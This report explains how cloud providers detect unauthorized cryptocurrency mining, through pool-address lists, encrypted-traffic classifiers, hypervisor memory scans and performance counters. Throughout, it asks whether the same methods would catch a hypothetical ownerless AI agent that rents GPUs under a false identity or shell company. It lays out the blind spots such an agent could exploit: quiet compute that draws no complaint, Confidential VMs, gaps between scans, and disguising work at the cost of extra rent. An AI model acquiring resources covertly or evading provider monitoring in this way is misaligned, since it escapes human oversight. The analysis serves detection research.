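# How Cloud Providers Detect Unauthorized Cryptocurrency Mining, and What That Implies for Spotting AI Agents That Use Computing Quietly

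## How mining works and why it is done on other people's computers

Cryptocurrency mining earns digital coins through computation. A mining computer guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle, often billions of times, and whoever guesses right collects newly issued coins. Mining needs little besides processing power, so people have often done it on computers that belong to someone else. Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, usually by the hour or second, have spent years looking for these miners among their customers. They have caught a good deal of mining by checking network connections, scanning the memory of running machines, measuring processor activity and watching for sudden jumps in spending.

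An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, could rent computers too. Suppose an agent has no accountable owner, rents graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that run many calculations in parallel and are widely used for AI), and pays its bills. Would the provider detect this "paying agent"?

Cloud providers often found mining, but their success would carry over to an AI agent only if they detected the miners by their computing, which was heavy and continuous, as the agent's would be. They may instead have noticed a connection to a known mining service, or heard from a victim who was billed for machines that nobody at the company had ordered. Those methods would do little against the agent, whose activity would be quiet compute use, meaning steady computing that, like that of many ordinary businesses, breaks no visible rule,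 is paid for by the customer, and draws no complaint.

### Renting a computer

A customer first opens an account, which links a name, contact details and a means of payment to everything the customer rents. An agent without an owner would also need an account, and would have to get one through a false identity, a shell company or a willing human. The customer then orders a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer with the number of processor cores and amount of memory the customer chooses and, for much more money, one or more GPUs. Providers also call a running VM an instance. Many VMs can share one physical machine.

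The hypervisor sits between the VMs and the hardware. Google Cloud's Peacock describes it in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* as the software that runs underneath customers' virtual machines and orchestrates them. This position matters for detection because the provider controls the hypervisor, while the customer controls what happens inside the VM, including any security program installed there.

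The provider also sets a quota, a cap on how many machines of a given type an account can run at once. New accounts often start with a GPU quota of zero or close to it, and the customer has to ask for more. An older account in good standing may have a generous quota, which is one reason it is worth stealing. Providers record usage continuously but commonly bill once a month, so weeks can pass between the first hour of computing and the first invoice.

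### Mining, step by step

A cryptocurrency keeps a shared record of payments and extends it in batches called blocks. No bank decides who may add the next block. Instead, under a rule called proof of work, whoever first finds a number that passes a computational test may add the block and receives new coins as a reward.

The test relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a random-looking number of fixed length. Changing one digit of the input completely changes the output. The mining program takes the data of the proposed block, adds a trial number, computes the hash and checks whether the result falls below a threshold called the target. If hashes are 256 bits long and the target is *T*, each try succeeds with probability *T*/2²⁵⁶, and success takes 2²⁵⁶/*T* tries on average. A failed try does not make the next one more likely to succeed. Mining therefore has no natural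 end, and a program that pauses earns less.

A single machine might wait many years for a block of its own. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that splits the work among many machines and shares the reward. The exchange goes like this:

1. The mining program connects to the pool, gives a wallet address to which the coins should go, and fetches a job, which consists of block data and a target.
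2. It hashes the data with one trial number after another.
3. The pool's target is far easier to meet than the network's. Whenever a hash falls below the pool's target, the program submits it as a share, which is evidence that the machine has been working.
4. Once in a while, a share from some machine in the pool also passes the network's harder test. The pool then publishes the block, collects the reward and pays each wallet roughly in proportion to its shares.

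If a machine computes 5,000 hashes a second and one hash in 100,000 meets the pool's target, the machine submits a share every 20 seconds on average. These messages are short, so mining produces little network traffic even though it keeps the processor fully loaded day and night.

### Why the reward rarely covers the rent

A miner's expected income per hour is (*h*/*H*) × *B* × *P*, where *h* is the machine's hash rate, *H* is the whole network's hash rate, *B* is the number of coins the network pays out per hour and *P* is the price of a coin. *B* stays roughly fixed because the network makes the test harder when more machines join. So as long as mining is profitable for anyone, people with cheap electricity and their own hardware keep adding machines, which raises *H* and pushes the income per hash down towards their costs. A cloud customer's rent has to cover the electricity, hardware,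 building, staff and provider's profit, and the income from mining is usually far too low to pay it.

Mining on rented cloud machines can earn far less than the rent. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022) of the cloud security company Sysdig traced payments to TeamTNT, a group (possibly one man) that had been breaking into badly secured cloud machines since late 2019. TeamTNT installed XMRig, the usual program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero on ordinary processors. The wallets that Sysdig could tie to the group had received about 40 Monero coins, worth some $8,100 at April 2022 prices. Sysdig then ran mining experiments on many machine configurations at Amazon's cloud service and found a median rental cost of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate, 40 coins would cost roughly $440,000, close to Sysdig's published figure of $430,000. Using the published figure, the victims' computers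 cost about $53 to rent for every dollar the miner earned.

An honest customer in the miner's place would have spent $1,000 on rent and received about $19 in Monero. A coin cost $11,000 to mine and sold for around $200, so even with a 90% discount on the machines, the customer would have paid $1,100 for it.

Sysdig modelled the $430,000 cost and did not add up real invoices. The figure may overstate victims' cash losses, because some of TeamTNT's targets were servers that their owners were already renting, and mining on those would not necessarily have raised the bill. The $8,100 is probably too low, since Monero hides its transactions and Lang expected that there were other wallets nobody had found. Counting those wallets would not change the ratio of cost to earnings, because each additional coin would have cost about another $11,000. The ratio does depend on the price of Monero, but the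 price would have had to rise more than fiftyfold for the renter to break even.

With a gap that wide, cloud mining makes sense when someone else pays. In cryptojacking, the miner takes over another customer's machines or accounts, and that customer pays. In freejacking, the miner uses free trials or free plans, and the provider bears the cost. Freejacking can yield very little. Sysdig estimated that PurpleUrchin, the campaign covered in The Stack's *A mystery threat actor is running an "abnormally" large freejacking campaign*, would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137. People who mine on their own accounts normally lose money if they pay the bill, and the provider bears the cost if they never meant to pay.

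In nearly every profitable case, then, someone loses money and has a reason to investigate. An AI agent that pays for its computing creates no such victim, and it doesn't have to earn back the rent by mining coins. At Sysdig's ratio, a miner who wants $1,000 a month must use $53,000 of machine time, which is hard to hide on one account. An agent could rent whatever amount its task required.

Miners can spread their work across many machines. Lang mentions an allegation that TeamTNT compromised more than 10,000 devices in a single campaign. If that is right, and if the $430,000 fell evenly on those devices, it comes to $43 each, which many companies would never notice on a cloud bill.

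### How much of the abuse was mining

The most often quoted figure comes from Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021), which reports that 86% of 50 recently compromised instances, or 43, were used for cryptocurrency mining. Five of the 50 scanned the internet for other vulnerable systems and four attacked other targets. These counts add up to 52, so at least one instance did more than one of these things. Even if Google had drawn the sample at random, it is small enough that the true share used for mining could plausibly lie anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

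*Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (Security Boulevard, 2024), a blog post by Anton Chuvakin, quotes lower figures from Google for later years. Mining was the motive in 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024. The 2021 figure of 86% was a share of machines, not intrusions, so the change of unit may partly explain the drop.

The series ends there. The chart of intrusions in Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) sorts them by what attackers did, such as moving to neighbouring systems (62.2%) or searching for private keys (13.7%), and has no category for mining. The missing category is not evidence of a decline, because an attacker who moves to a neighbouring system may well be looking for somewhere to mine.

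The closest recent figure concerns React2Shell, a flaw in the React web software that let outsiders run their own code on vulnerable servers. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60 separate campaigns exploited the flaw within about a week in December 2025. Mining was still the most common aim, at 40% of campaigns, followed by installing backdoors at 21% and stealing credentials at 18%. The 40% covers campaigns against one flaw, so it can't be compared directly with the 86% figure, which counts compromised machines, because a single campaign may infect ten servers or ten thousand.

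The incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, handled in the second half of 2025 look different. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), attackers targeted data in 73% of the cloud-related incidents, and the breakdown of aims gives no share for mining. Yet Google also saw attackers install XMRig within about 48 hours of React2Shell's announcement. Presumably the two findings reflect different clients. A company that discovers a mining program can delete it and patch the server, and it is more likely to call in consultants when someone has stolen its customer records.

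There is little sign that criminals have lost interest. The security company CrowdStrike counted a 171% rise in financially motivated attacks on the cloud in the year to June 2026, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026). That figure covers all such attacks, including those seeking mining capacity.

These percentages are shares of detected abuse, and because mining is unusually easy to detect, they can overstate how much of all abuse is mining. Suppose there were 100 mining intrusions and 100 quiet data thefts, and defenders found 86 of the first and 14 of the second. Mining would make up 86% of known cases but only half of all cases. Lang acknowledged that espionage may have gone unseen while Sysdig was counting miners. Quiet intrusions can also go on for a long time. Google Cloud describes one spying group that kept its access to a victim for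 over two years and another that went undetected for at least 18 months.

To argue from miners to the paying agent, we would want to know what fraction of all mining the providers caught. The 86% is the fraction of caught machines that were mining, which can be high even if the providers missed most of the mining.

### Ordinary processors and GPUs

The paying agent rents GPUs, but most of the miners in this record did not. Which chip suits a coin depends on the coin's hash function. Bitcoin miners use purpose-built chips that cloud customers usually cannot rent, and Monero's function favours ordinary processors. Ethereum's was the main coin for GPU owners until September 2022, when Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, under which people who lock up coins as a deposit take turns adding blocks. This ended the hashing race. GPUs could still mine some smaller coins, but those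 networks paid out far less in total (a small *B* × *P* in the income formula), and many of Ethereum's former miners turned to them at once, which sharply raised *H*.

Most cloud mining already used ordinary processors by then. Sysdig (2022) announced its TeamTNT figures on 28 September 2022, within weeks of Ethereum's change, but it had priced the coins in April. Lang explained that attackers preferred Monero because most cloud machines have no GPU, and added that mining on GPUs would have been more lucrative. Ethereum's switch removed most of the incentive to mine on GPUs. Attackers continued to mine Monero. Those who rushed to exploit React2Shell installed XMRig, and Google Cloud describes a campaign from the second quarter of 2024 in which attackers used Kinsing malware to break into exposed databases and mine Monero.

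Google's 86% figure doesn't show the GPU share from before the switch, because it combines mining that used different resources. In the fuller wording quoted in The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021), the mining typically consumed "CPU/GPU resources", or storage space in the case of Chia, a coin that rewards disk capacity. Providers have thus had far more chances to study Monero mining on ordinary processors than to study any kind of mining on the chips most useful to an AI agent.

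Wiz documented a mining campaign against clusters that run Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. The attackers used Ray's scheduling features to push their workloads onto machines with GPUs. Someone who breaks into such a cluster today could instead run AI models on it or sell access to them. THE Journal lists access to large language models, along with mining capacity, among the things that cloud criminals now pursue.

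## Network connections to mining pools

A computer can calculate hashes offline, but it needs a network connection to earn anything from them. Its block data goes stale whenever another miner completes a block, about every ten minutes for Bitcoin, so it needs a steady supply of new jobs. It also has to submit its shares, which is the only way a pool miner earns revenue, according to the internet infrastructure company Akamai.

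A miner working without a pool still needs a connection to fetch block data from the cryptocurrency's network and publish any block it finds. Few miners work this way. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) calculated that even a purpose-built Bitcoin machine of the time would need 7.44 years on average to find one block alone. A defender who records a machine's connections can therefore look for communication with a pool without looking inside the machine.

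### The Stratum protocol

Most pools use Stratum, a set of message formats that replaced an older mining protocol in late 2012, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol*. In the original version, each message is readable text that names an operation. A Bitcoin miner first sends a subscribe message that identifies its software, then an authorize message with an account name. The pool sets the difficulty of a share and sends a job, with a flag for whether the miner should drop earlier work. To submit a share, the miner returns the job's identifier and the trial number that worked, and the pool accepts or rejects it. Monero's version combines subscribing and authorizing in one login message, and the pool's reply contains the first job.

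The difficulty setting helps determine how often a miner sends shares to the pool. A share of difficulty *D* takes about *D* × 2³² hashes on average, so a Bitcoin machine computing *h* hashes a second submits one about every *D* × 2³²/*h* seconds. Pools raise *D* for fast machines to avoid too many messages, and lower it for slow ones so that they can still show progress.

An observer can use the formula in reverse to estimate a miner's speed from the timing of its shares. At F2Pool, a large Bitcoin pool, Recabarren and Carbunar found that every new connection started at a difficulty of 1,024 and stayed there for about 50 shares. A machine that takes 46 seconds to find those 50 shares is computing roughly 4.8 trillion hashes a second. They predicted a miner's daily payout with a mean error of about 9.5%, using only the times of packets (the small units in which networks carry data). Encryption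 would not have prevented this, because it doesn't hide when the miner sends a message.

The messages are uniform as well as short. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. The paper's recording of Monero mining at one pool contained 65,152 packets over almost 27 hours, or about 41 a minute. At around 100 bytes each, that comes to about 6 megabytes a day, the size of a couple of photographs, which is too little for a defender watching for large transfers to notice.

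### Known addresses and domain names

The simplest way to find this traffic is to compare each connection's destination with a list of known pool addresses. Public pools advertise their addresses so that miners can find them, which means defenders can collect them too. Defenders can also log domain name lookups and flag any for known pools. Mining programs usually store a pool's domain name, and the machine must look up the matching IP address before it can connect.

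Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells both checks as part of a monitoring service called GuardDuty. *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* documents them for EC2, AWS's virtual machine service. One alert uses flow logs, which record the addresses a machine exchanged traffic with but not the content. GuardDuty raises it when a machine contacts an address associated with Bitcoin or other cryptocurrency activity. The other uses logs of domain-name lookups. Both alerts have a default severity of "High", while an alert for an unusual amount of traffic to some destination is rated "Medium".

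Lists of known domains always lag behind new ones. In 2021 Amazon added a machine-learning model to GuardDuty that scores domains the service has not seen before. The model uses a domain's popularity, its history and its association with known malicious or cryptocurrency-related domains and addresses, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model to expand threat detection*. Customers can also install a small monitoring program on the machine, which can identify the running process that made a connection, as AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* describes.

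The alert goes to the customer. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* defines a finding as a notification in an account that has enabled GuardDuty, so a company that never switched the service on receives nothing. This makes sense for victims of cryptojacking, but it does much less about customers who mine on their own accounts, because they receive the warning themselves. AWS tells customers who intended to mine how to silence the alert, with a rule that names the finding and the machine. Customers who didn't intend to mine should assume that an intruder has taken over the machine.

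The alert can also be triggered by activity other than mining, such as a company managing cryptocurrency payments on a cloud server. The checks based on flow logs don't cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

Address lists miss pools that don't advertise. Some are private pools, and others are relays, which pass messages between miners and a public pool so that the miners' machines never contact the pool directly. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Under the Dark*, searched the internet for both and found 7,629 in 59 countries. A third were active for less than a day, which leaves little time to put them on a list.

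### Reading the messages

Stratum messages are worded so distinctively that a defender can search unencrypted network traffic for them. This detects connections to private pools as easily as to public ones. A match isn't quite proof of mining, because Stratum began as a protocol for a Bitcoin wallet and some wallet services still use it.

Reading every packet on a busy network takes a lot of computing and exposes the contents of everyone's unencrypted traffic. The larger problem is that most pools now offer encrypted connections. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) monitored a university network for ten months and found that 17.6% of the mining connections it recorded were encrypted. The true share was probably higher, since encrypted mining is harder to find and confirm. The opening of an encrypted connection did not help much either, because 69.2% of the pools involved used a version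 of encryption that also hides the server's certificate, which would otherwise show its name. Stratum's successor, Stratum V2, encrypts the mining channel by design.

### Recognizing encrypted mining by its shape

The size, timing and order of the packets remain visible. Researchers have trained classifiers on these features and published very high accuracy figures, which deserve some suspicion. *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) reports an accuracy of over 99% for a system based on the intervals between packets. When Xi and colleagues retested the system on a wider range of mining set-ups, it detected 84.4% of the mining. It detected 14.8% of deliberately disguised mining traffic that it had not been trained on. The intervals varied too much with the coin, the pool and the hardware for one miner's traffic to be a reliable guide to another's.

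MineShark, a system by Xi and colleagues, also uses the order of the messages. It divides a connection into short runs of packets and turns each run into a four-row grid, with two rows for packet sizes and two for the delays between packets, all in sequence. A neural network then checks the grid for repeating patterns. In mining, the pool sends a job, the miner returns a result and the pool confirms it, and this order is the same for every coin and machine.

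The training and test data contained 75 ordinary mining connections, 243 disguised ones and 22,582 connections from normal traffic. The first version of the detector caught 94.8% of the mining and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the normal traffic. A version also trained on disguised mining caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 0.1%.

Those tests used roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic. Mining is extremely rare on a real network, so most flags can be false even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The university's network produced about 10,000 runs of packets a second for MineShark to classify, or about 864 million a day. At that rate, MineShark would wrongly flag about 864,000 of them every day.

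Xi and colleagues therefore focus mostly on checking connections after they have been flagged. MineShark first groups the flagged connections by destination. Many visits to a popular website may each look like mining for a moment, while connections to a real pool look like mining for hours, so the system discards destinations where more than 90% of the flagged visits look suspicious only once. This step cut false alarms from the order of 100,000 a day to the order of 100. MineShark then ranks the remaining destinations and sends some of them the opening message that a mining program would send. If a server replies as a pool would, it is almost certainly a pool.

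Over ten months in 2023, MineShark found 105 pools that the university's commercial security systems had not yet blocked. Its average lead was five days for unencrypted mining and nineteen for encrypted mining, and the commercial systems never caught 13 of the pools. This is good evidence that the shape of traffic can reveal miners that other methods miss, but it doesn't show that MineShark is better than commercial systems overall. The 105 exclude every pool that the commercial systems blocked first, because blocking left no working connections for MineShark to analyse.

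Nobody knows how much mining on that network escaped every system. The laboratory figure of 98.9% may have been optimistic. When Xi and colleagues added mining traffic from the live network to their tests, the detection rate was 82.3%. It reached 93.3% only after they retrained the system on such traffic, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.7%.

Shi and colleagues tested CryptoCatch on a realistic mix of connections, using six hours of encrypted traffic captured on a campus network. Of the 28,074 connections, they identified 150 as mining from the pools' addresses. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150, or 88%. It also flagged 3.85% of the 27,924 harmless connections, or about 1,075. Because mining was so rare, the classifier raised about eight false alarms for every mining connection it found.

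Sending a greeting to each suspected pool removed all the false alarms. In a separate trial, 147 of 149 pool addresses responded to a greeting, but most were public pools, and the researchers had set up many of the others with default settings. Operators who admit only known miners could ignore greetings from anyone else, which would leave the officer with the original 1,075 alarms.

Both systems ran on university networks. Cloud customers run many programs that hold long, regular connections, such as those that report a server's health every few seconds, so the false-positive rate on a cloud network could be quite different. A cloud provider that wanted to use such a classifier would have to measure that rate on its own traffic.

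### A mining server that was also an AI gateway

A case from June 2026 shows what network evidence can and can't establish about a cloud machine. The security company Darktrace was monitoring a customer's AWS environment, which included a virtual machine named LiteLLM-Proxy. As its name suggests, the machine appeared to run LiteLLM, a gateway program that checks who is making a request, passes it to an AI model and keeps logs. The machine had permission to use resources in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models.

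Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reconstructs the events from network records. The machine accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet, and outside addresses made many short connections to it, which suggests that someone was guessing passwords. It then downloaded 3.42 megabytes from a server that appeared to host the mining program XMRig. A few minutes later, on 12 June, it connected to a mining pool and kept reconnecting.

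These connections were encrypted and used port 443, the standard port for secure web traffic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), one such connection is not suspicious by itself. The machine stood out because of where and how often it connected, and because there was no similar traffic elsewhere in the customer's environment. The activity triggered an automatic cryptomining alert. Darktrace's analysts reviewed it and told the customer, and the machine was later shut down.

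Darktrace could not confirm that any of the login attempts had succeeded, so password guessing is only a plausible way in. It had no logs from inside the machine and could not tell how the mining program had started. The next day, a different user's account issued a command that it had not used for at least three months. The command appeared to come from Vietnam, although the user's activity had mostly come from Amazon addresses. Someone using the same account's access key also tried and failed to list and run AI models on Bedrock, and attempted to create a new user. Darktrace found too little evidence to connect this activity to the mining, though the same intruder could have been behind both.

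The evidence of mining is indirect but strong, since a miner's download followed within minutes by repeated connections to a pool has few innocent explanations. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, also lists mining among the activities in attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. But the pool connections revealed this intruder, and someone who quietly used the gateway's access to AI models instead of mining would have had no reason to contact a pool.

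### What it costs a miner to hide

Encrypting mining traffic takes little computation. Recabarren and Carbunar estimated that standard web encryption would add about an hour of processing a day for a pool server with 16,000 miners, or less than a quarter of a second per miner. Encryption prevents detectors from searching the traffic for Stratum's wording, but it doesn't hide the destination.

A private relay hides the pool's address and can be effective when combined with encryption. Zhang and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the unlisted pools that used encryption had been flagged on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security companies. However, someone has to run the relay and replace it when defenders find it. A relay that serves many hijacked machines also links them, so finding one can expose the rest. These drawbacks are still small compared with the possible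 income. Zhang and colleagues estimated an average return of 2,750% for criminals who mine through unlisted pools.

Disguising the timing of the traffic takes more work, and miners can delay messages only so much because pools reject shares that arrive too late. Shi and colleagues found that the leading mining programs offered encryption but no way to disguise traffic patterns, and they judged that most miners didn't need one. That may be only because few networks look for these patterns, and miners would have a reason to hide them if more networks did. Even against the strongest disguise in its tests, MineShark detected 90.5% of the mining.

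Detection works as well as it does because most mining goes through a few pools. Shi and colleagues found that the ten largest pools supplied over 92% of the computing power on each of the networks they studied (Bitcoin, Monero and the surviving offshoots of Ethereum), and that all of those pools could be reached through 124 addresses. Unlisted pools are harder to find, but they must still communicate with mining programs. Zhang and colleagues found thousands of them among the roughly four billion IPv4 addresses using only three versions of the Stratum greeting.

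## Memory scans and processor measurements

A miner who hides the pool behind a relay still has to keep a mining program in the rented machine's memory while it runs. The provider controls the hypervisor underneath the machine, so it can read that memory without the customer's help. It can also measure how the processor behaves.

### Scanning memory from the hypervisor

Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scans a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. The usual alternative is a security program inside the virtual machine, which the customer has to install and an intruder may be able to switch off. Peacock wrote that Google wanted to collect signals without asking customers to run extra software, and that scanning from the hypervisor is hard to tamper with.

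Google Cloud says the service scans each VM immediately after the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. The VM keeps running during the scan and loses no processor time. The service examines the names and processor time of running applications, hashes of memory pages, the processor's performance counters and information about the machine code that has run. It compares this data with signatures of known mining software. When it finds a match, it tries to identify the process responsible, and it reports each process it identifies once a day.

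A program that mines all day will be in memory during every scan. One that ran for ten minutes at a random time and then erased itself from memory would have a one-in-three chance of overlapping a scan. After five such runs, the chance of at least one overlap would be about 87%, and the miner would have earned less than an hour's income.

### How a match works

The service has two ways of recognizing a miner, and the first compares hashes. Computers divide memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes. For example, suppose an invented mining program, DigFast 2.0, has code that fills 500 pages. Google obtains a copy, hashes each page and stores the 500 results. During a scan, the service hashes the pages in a customer's memory and finds 480 of the stored results. Two different pages almost never have the same hash, so DigFast 2.0 is almost certainly there. An intruder can't avoid this check by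 renaming the program, because its pages stay the same.

Suppose DigFast's author now changes one number in the code. One page gets a new hash and the other 499 still match. But recompiling the source code into machine code with different settings shifts instructions throughout the program, and perhaps only ten pages match. Google would then need a copy of the new version. The sample alert in Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* names a specific version, XMRig 6.12.2, and has a field for the percentage of pages that matched.

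The second method uses YARA rules, which describe patterns to search for in data. Suppose the hash function of DigFast's coin always multiplies by 73,914,057. A rule could flag any process whose memory contains both that number and the text "share accepted". Every program that mines the coin needs the number, so the rule still works after the author rebuilds DigFast, and it may catch rival programs too. The author could evade it by storing two smaller numbers and adding them only when the program needs the sum. A rule that searched only for the number might flag a wallet program that checks blocks, which is why this example also requires the text.

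Google lists about 70 mining programs for hash matching, along with ten YARA rules. Five target particular programs, such as XMRig. The other five match Monero miners in general or routines that several miners share, such as the Scrypt hash function. The hash list also has a generic entry for an unknown miner, but Google does not say what triggers it.

Many of the listed programs mine on GPUs. In describing the scans, Google mentions processor measurements and the machine's main memory, but not the GPU's own memory. The service can still recognize a GPU miner because part of the program runs on the CPU, preparing work and passing it to the GPU.

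A match shows that a program is in memory, but not that it is mining. Google's list includes Geth, for example, which people have also run to take part in the Ethereum network without mining.

### What the scans miss

The scans don't work on Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory to protect it from outsiders, including the provider. The processor encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled data. When Google launched the scanning service, Peacock also promised that it would never process memory from these machines. A hospital might use a Confidential VM to protect patient records, but someone could also use one to hide a miner. The provider could still see how much processor time the machine used and how much traffic it sent.

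The service does not support machines with Arm processors, and it covers Windows miners poorly because its signatures are mostly for Linux programs. When a miner stops matching its signatures, the scan does not show whether the miner has gone or has changed to avoid detection. Google therefore leaves the alert open until the customer's security team closes it.

Many customers don't have the service. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* places it in the paid Premium and Enterprise tiers of Security Command Center, Google's security product, which also has a more basic Standard tier that is free. Premium customers get the scans by default but can turn them off for a single project or their whole organization.

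As with Amazon's GuardDuty, the alerts go to the customer, so they do little to stop people who mine on their own accounts. Those people can also decline to buy Premium. Google forbids mining in its terms of service and says it may notify customers of suspected mining by other means, which it does not describe.

Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, Premium and Enterprise customers can claim up to $1 million in credits a year for computing costs from mining attacks that Google failed to detect. This could be a substantial commitment, since Peacock says a single attack can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. The exclusions closely match the scanner's limitations, and include Windows machines and Confidential VMs. The programme also excludes Google's Kubernetes service, which runs software in containers (lightweight packages that hold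 a program and everything it needs), and any mining that the customer started.

The offer suggests that Google expects to miss few attacks on the machines it covers. The guarantee is limited, though, because Google's obligation ends with the first warning, even if that warning is only about a leaked password or key. A customer could receive that warning, never hear about the miner, and have no claim for the costs that followed.

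### What Google reads, and what it promises

A running machine's memory can hold passwords, customer records and readable copies of files that are encrypted on disk. Google says its service analyses only what it needs to detect threats, processes the data with automated systems, and encrypts it in transit. The service scans memory in the region where the machine runs, but may store the resulting alerts and some account details elsewhere. It also keeps basic diagnostic and statistical information about the projects it protects.

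These are promises about how Google uses its access. The hypervisor can read all the memory of an ordinary VM, and the customer can't check from inside the VM what it has read. Google's promises may therefore limit detection of a paying agent more than the technology does. Google could start scanning for common AI software at any time, but it would have to explain to many customers why their ordinary programs now counted as threats.

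### Matching a program and recognizing an activity

Hash matching detects only programs that somebody has already obtained a copy of and judged unwanted. A detector can instead try to recognize a type of activity, such as mining, regardless of which program performs it. Google's rule for Scrypt partly does this, since it matches a calculation that several miners share. Processor measurements can go further because they require no knowledge of the program's code.

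The paying agent might run PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running AI models. A scanner could match PyTorch's memory pages as precisely as XMRig's, but it would flag many legitimate GPU customers. Matching works for miners because Google forbids mining and few customers have any other reason to run XMRig on a rented server.

Google has applied program matching to AI agents. In August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) released detectors for malicious "skills", capabilities that an agent can load. The detectors cover three services on which customers run containers or agents, and they look for malicious programs that Google's threat-intelligence staff or systems have already tagged as skills. They would find no match if an agent used only ordinary software.

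Recognizing an activity can reveal a program nobody has seen before, but it only identifies a category, such as "mining" or "AI training". The provider still has to decide whether the customer is allowed to do it. For mining, the provider can decide from its terms of service. But AI training is one of the main reasons people rent GPUs, so detecting it is not enough to show misuse.

### Counting events inside the processor

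Processors contain hardware performance counters, which count events such as failed attempts to find data in the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor's cores. Programmers use these counters to diagnose slow software. The counters can also reveal mining, because a miner repeats one calculation millions of times and so produces the same mix of events second after second. The mix differs between coins because Bitcoin's calculation mostly exercises the processor, while Monero's makes heavy use of memory.

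Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tested this on two laptops. They mined 11 cryptocurrencies, each with a different algorithm, and ran 11 ordinary tasks, including video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation, a video call, a game and a stress test. They recorded each program 50 times, which gave 1,100 samples per laptop. For each sample, they measured 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds, a total of 8,400 readings. They condensed these into 336 statistics, such as averages and variances, and trained a classifier on 90% of the samples.

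On the remaining 10%, the classifier separated mining from other work with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, over ten rounds with different splits. Five-second samples worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The classifier also correctly identified which coin a miner was mining almost 99% of the time.

Gangwal and colleagues also trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher, so the classifier was recognizing the calculation rather than the particular program. But a classifier trained on one processor model did not work on the other, so a provider would need to collect new recordings for every type of processor it rents out. This is tedious but feasible, because the number of types is limited.

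The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about false alarms. All 11 ordinary tasks appeared in the training data, so the classifier was never tested on an unfamiliar legitimate program, and a cloud provider's customers run many thousands of those. Each round tested about 110 samples, half of them mining, so ten rounds produced about 550 classifications of ordinary work. That is too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

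The measurements also came from inside the laptops, one program at a time. Reading the counters usually requires administrator rights (*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*, 2025). That is much less of an obstacle for a provider that controls the hypervisor than for ordinary security software. Google's service reads performance counters, but its documented mining alerts come from hash matches and YARA rules.

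Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues take a narrower approach and count the instructions that hash functions use most. They report that this still works when a miner slows down or divides its work among several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. But other software computes hashes too. A backup program may hash every file it copies, so a detector's threshold would need to be higher than the count such a program produces.

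### What it costs a miner to slow down

A miner can disguise the mining by doing less of it, or by running other calculations alongside it to disturb the measurements. Gangwal and colleagues argued that both methods reduce the number of hashes and therefore the profit. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained classifiers to separate AI training from other GPU work, and similarly argued that a customer who disguises a training run loses speed.

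The argument is right about hourly income, but Gangwal and colleagues also assumed that a miner wants to hash as fast as possible. Criminals who pay no rent may earn more by mining slowly if that lets them avoid detection for longer. For example, a miner that runs at half speed for 30 days before being caught would earn 50% more than one that runs at full speed for 10. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) still lists poor accuracy against disguised miners among the weaknesses of existing tools for Linux clouds, along with the computing that constant monitoring requires.

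An agent that rents its GPUs would have to pay extra rent to disguise its work. If it left them idle half the time, it would pay twice as much for the same work. A miner can compare that loss with the price of a coin, while the amount an agent would accept losing would depend on how much money it had and how urgent its task was.

### A magnetic signature of GPU mining

Counters on the ordinary processor reveal little about work on a GPU. Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, found that their detector failed when the miner switched to a GPU. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) reports that the detector had been 96% accurate for mining on ordinary processors, and that it detected 99.86% of the GPU miners once the researchers added GPU measurements, including power use, temperature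 and utilization.

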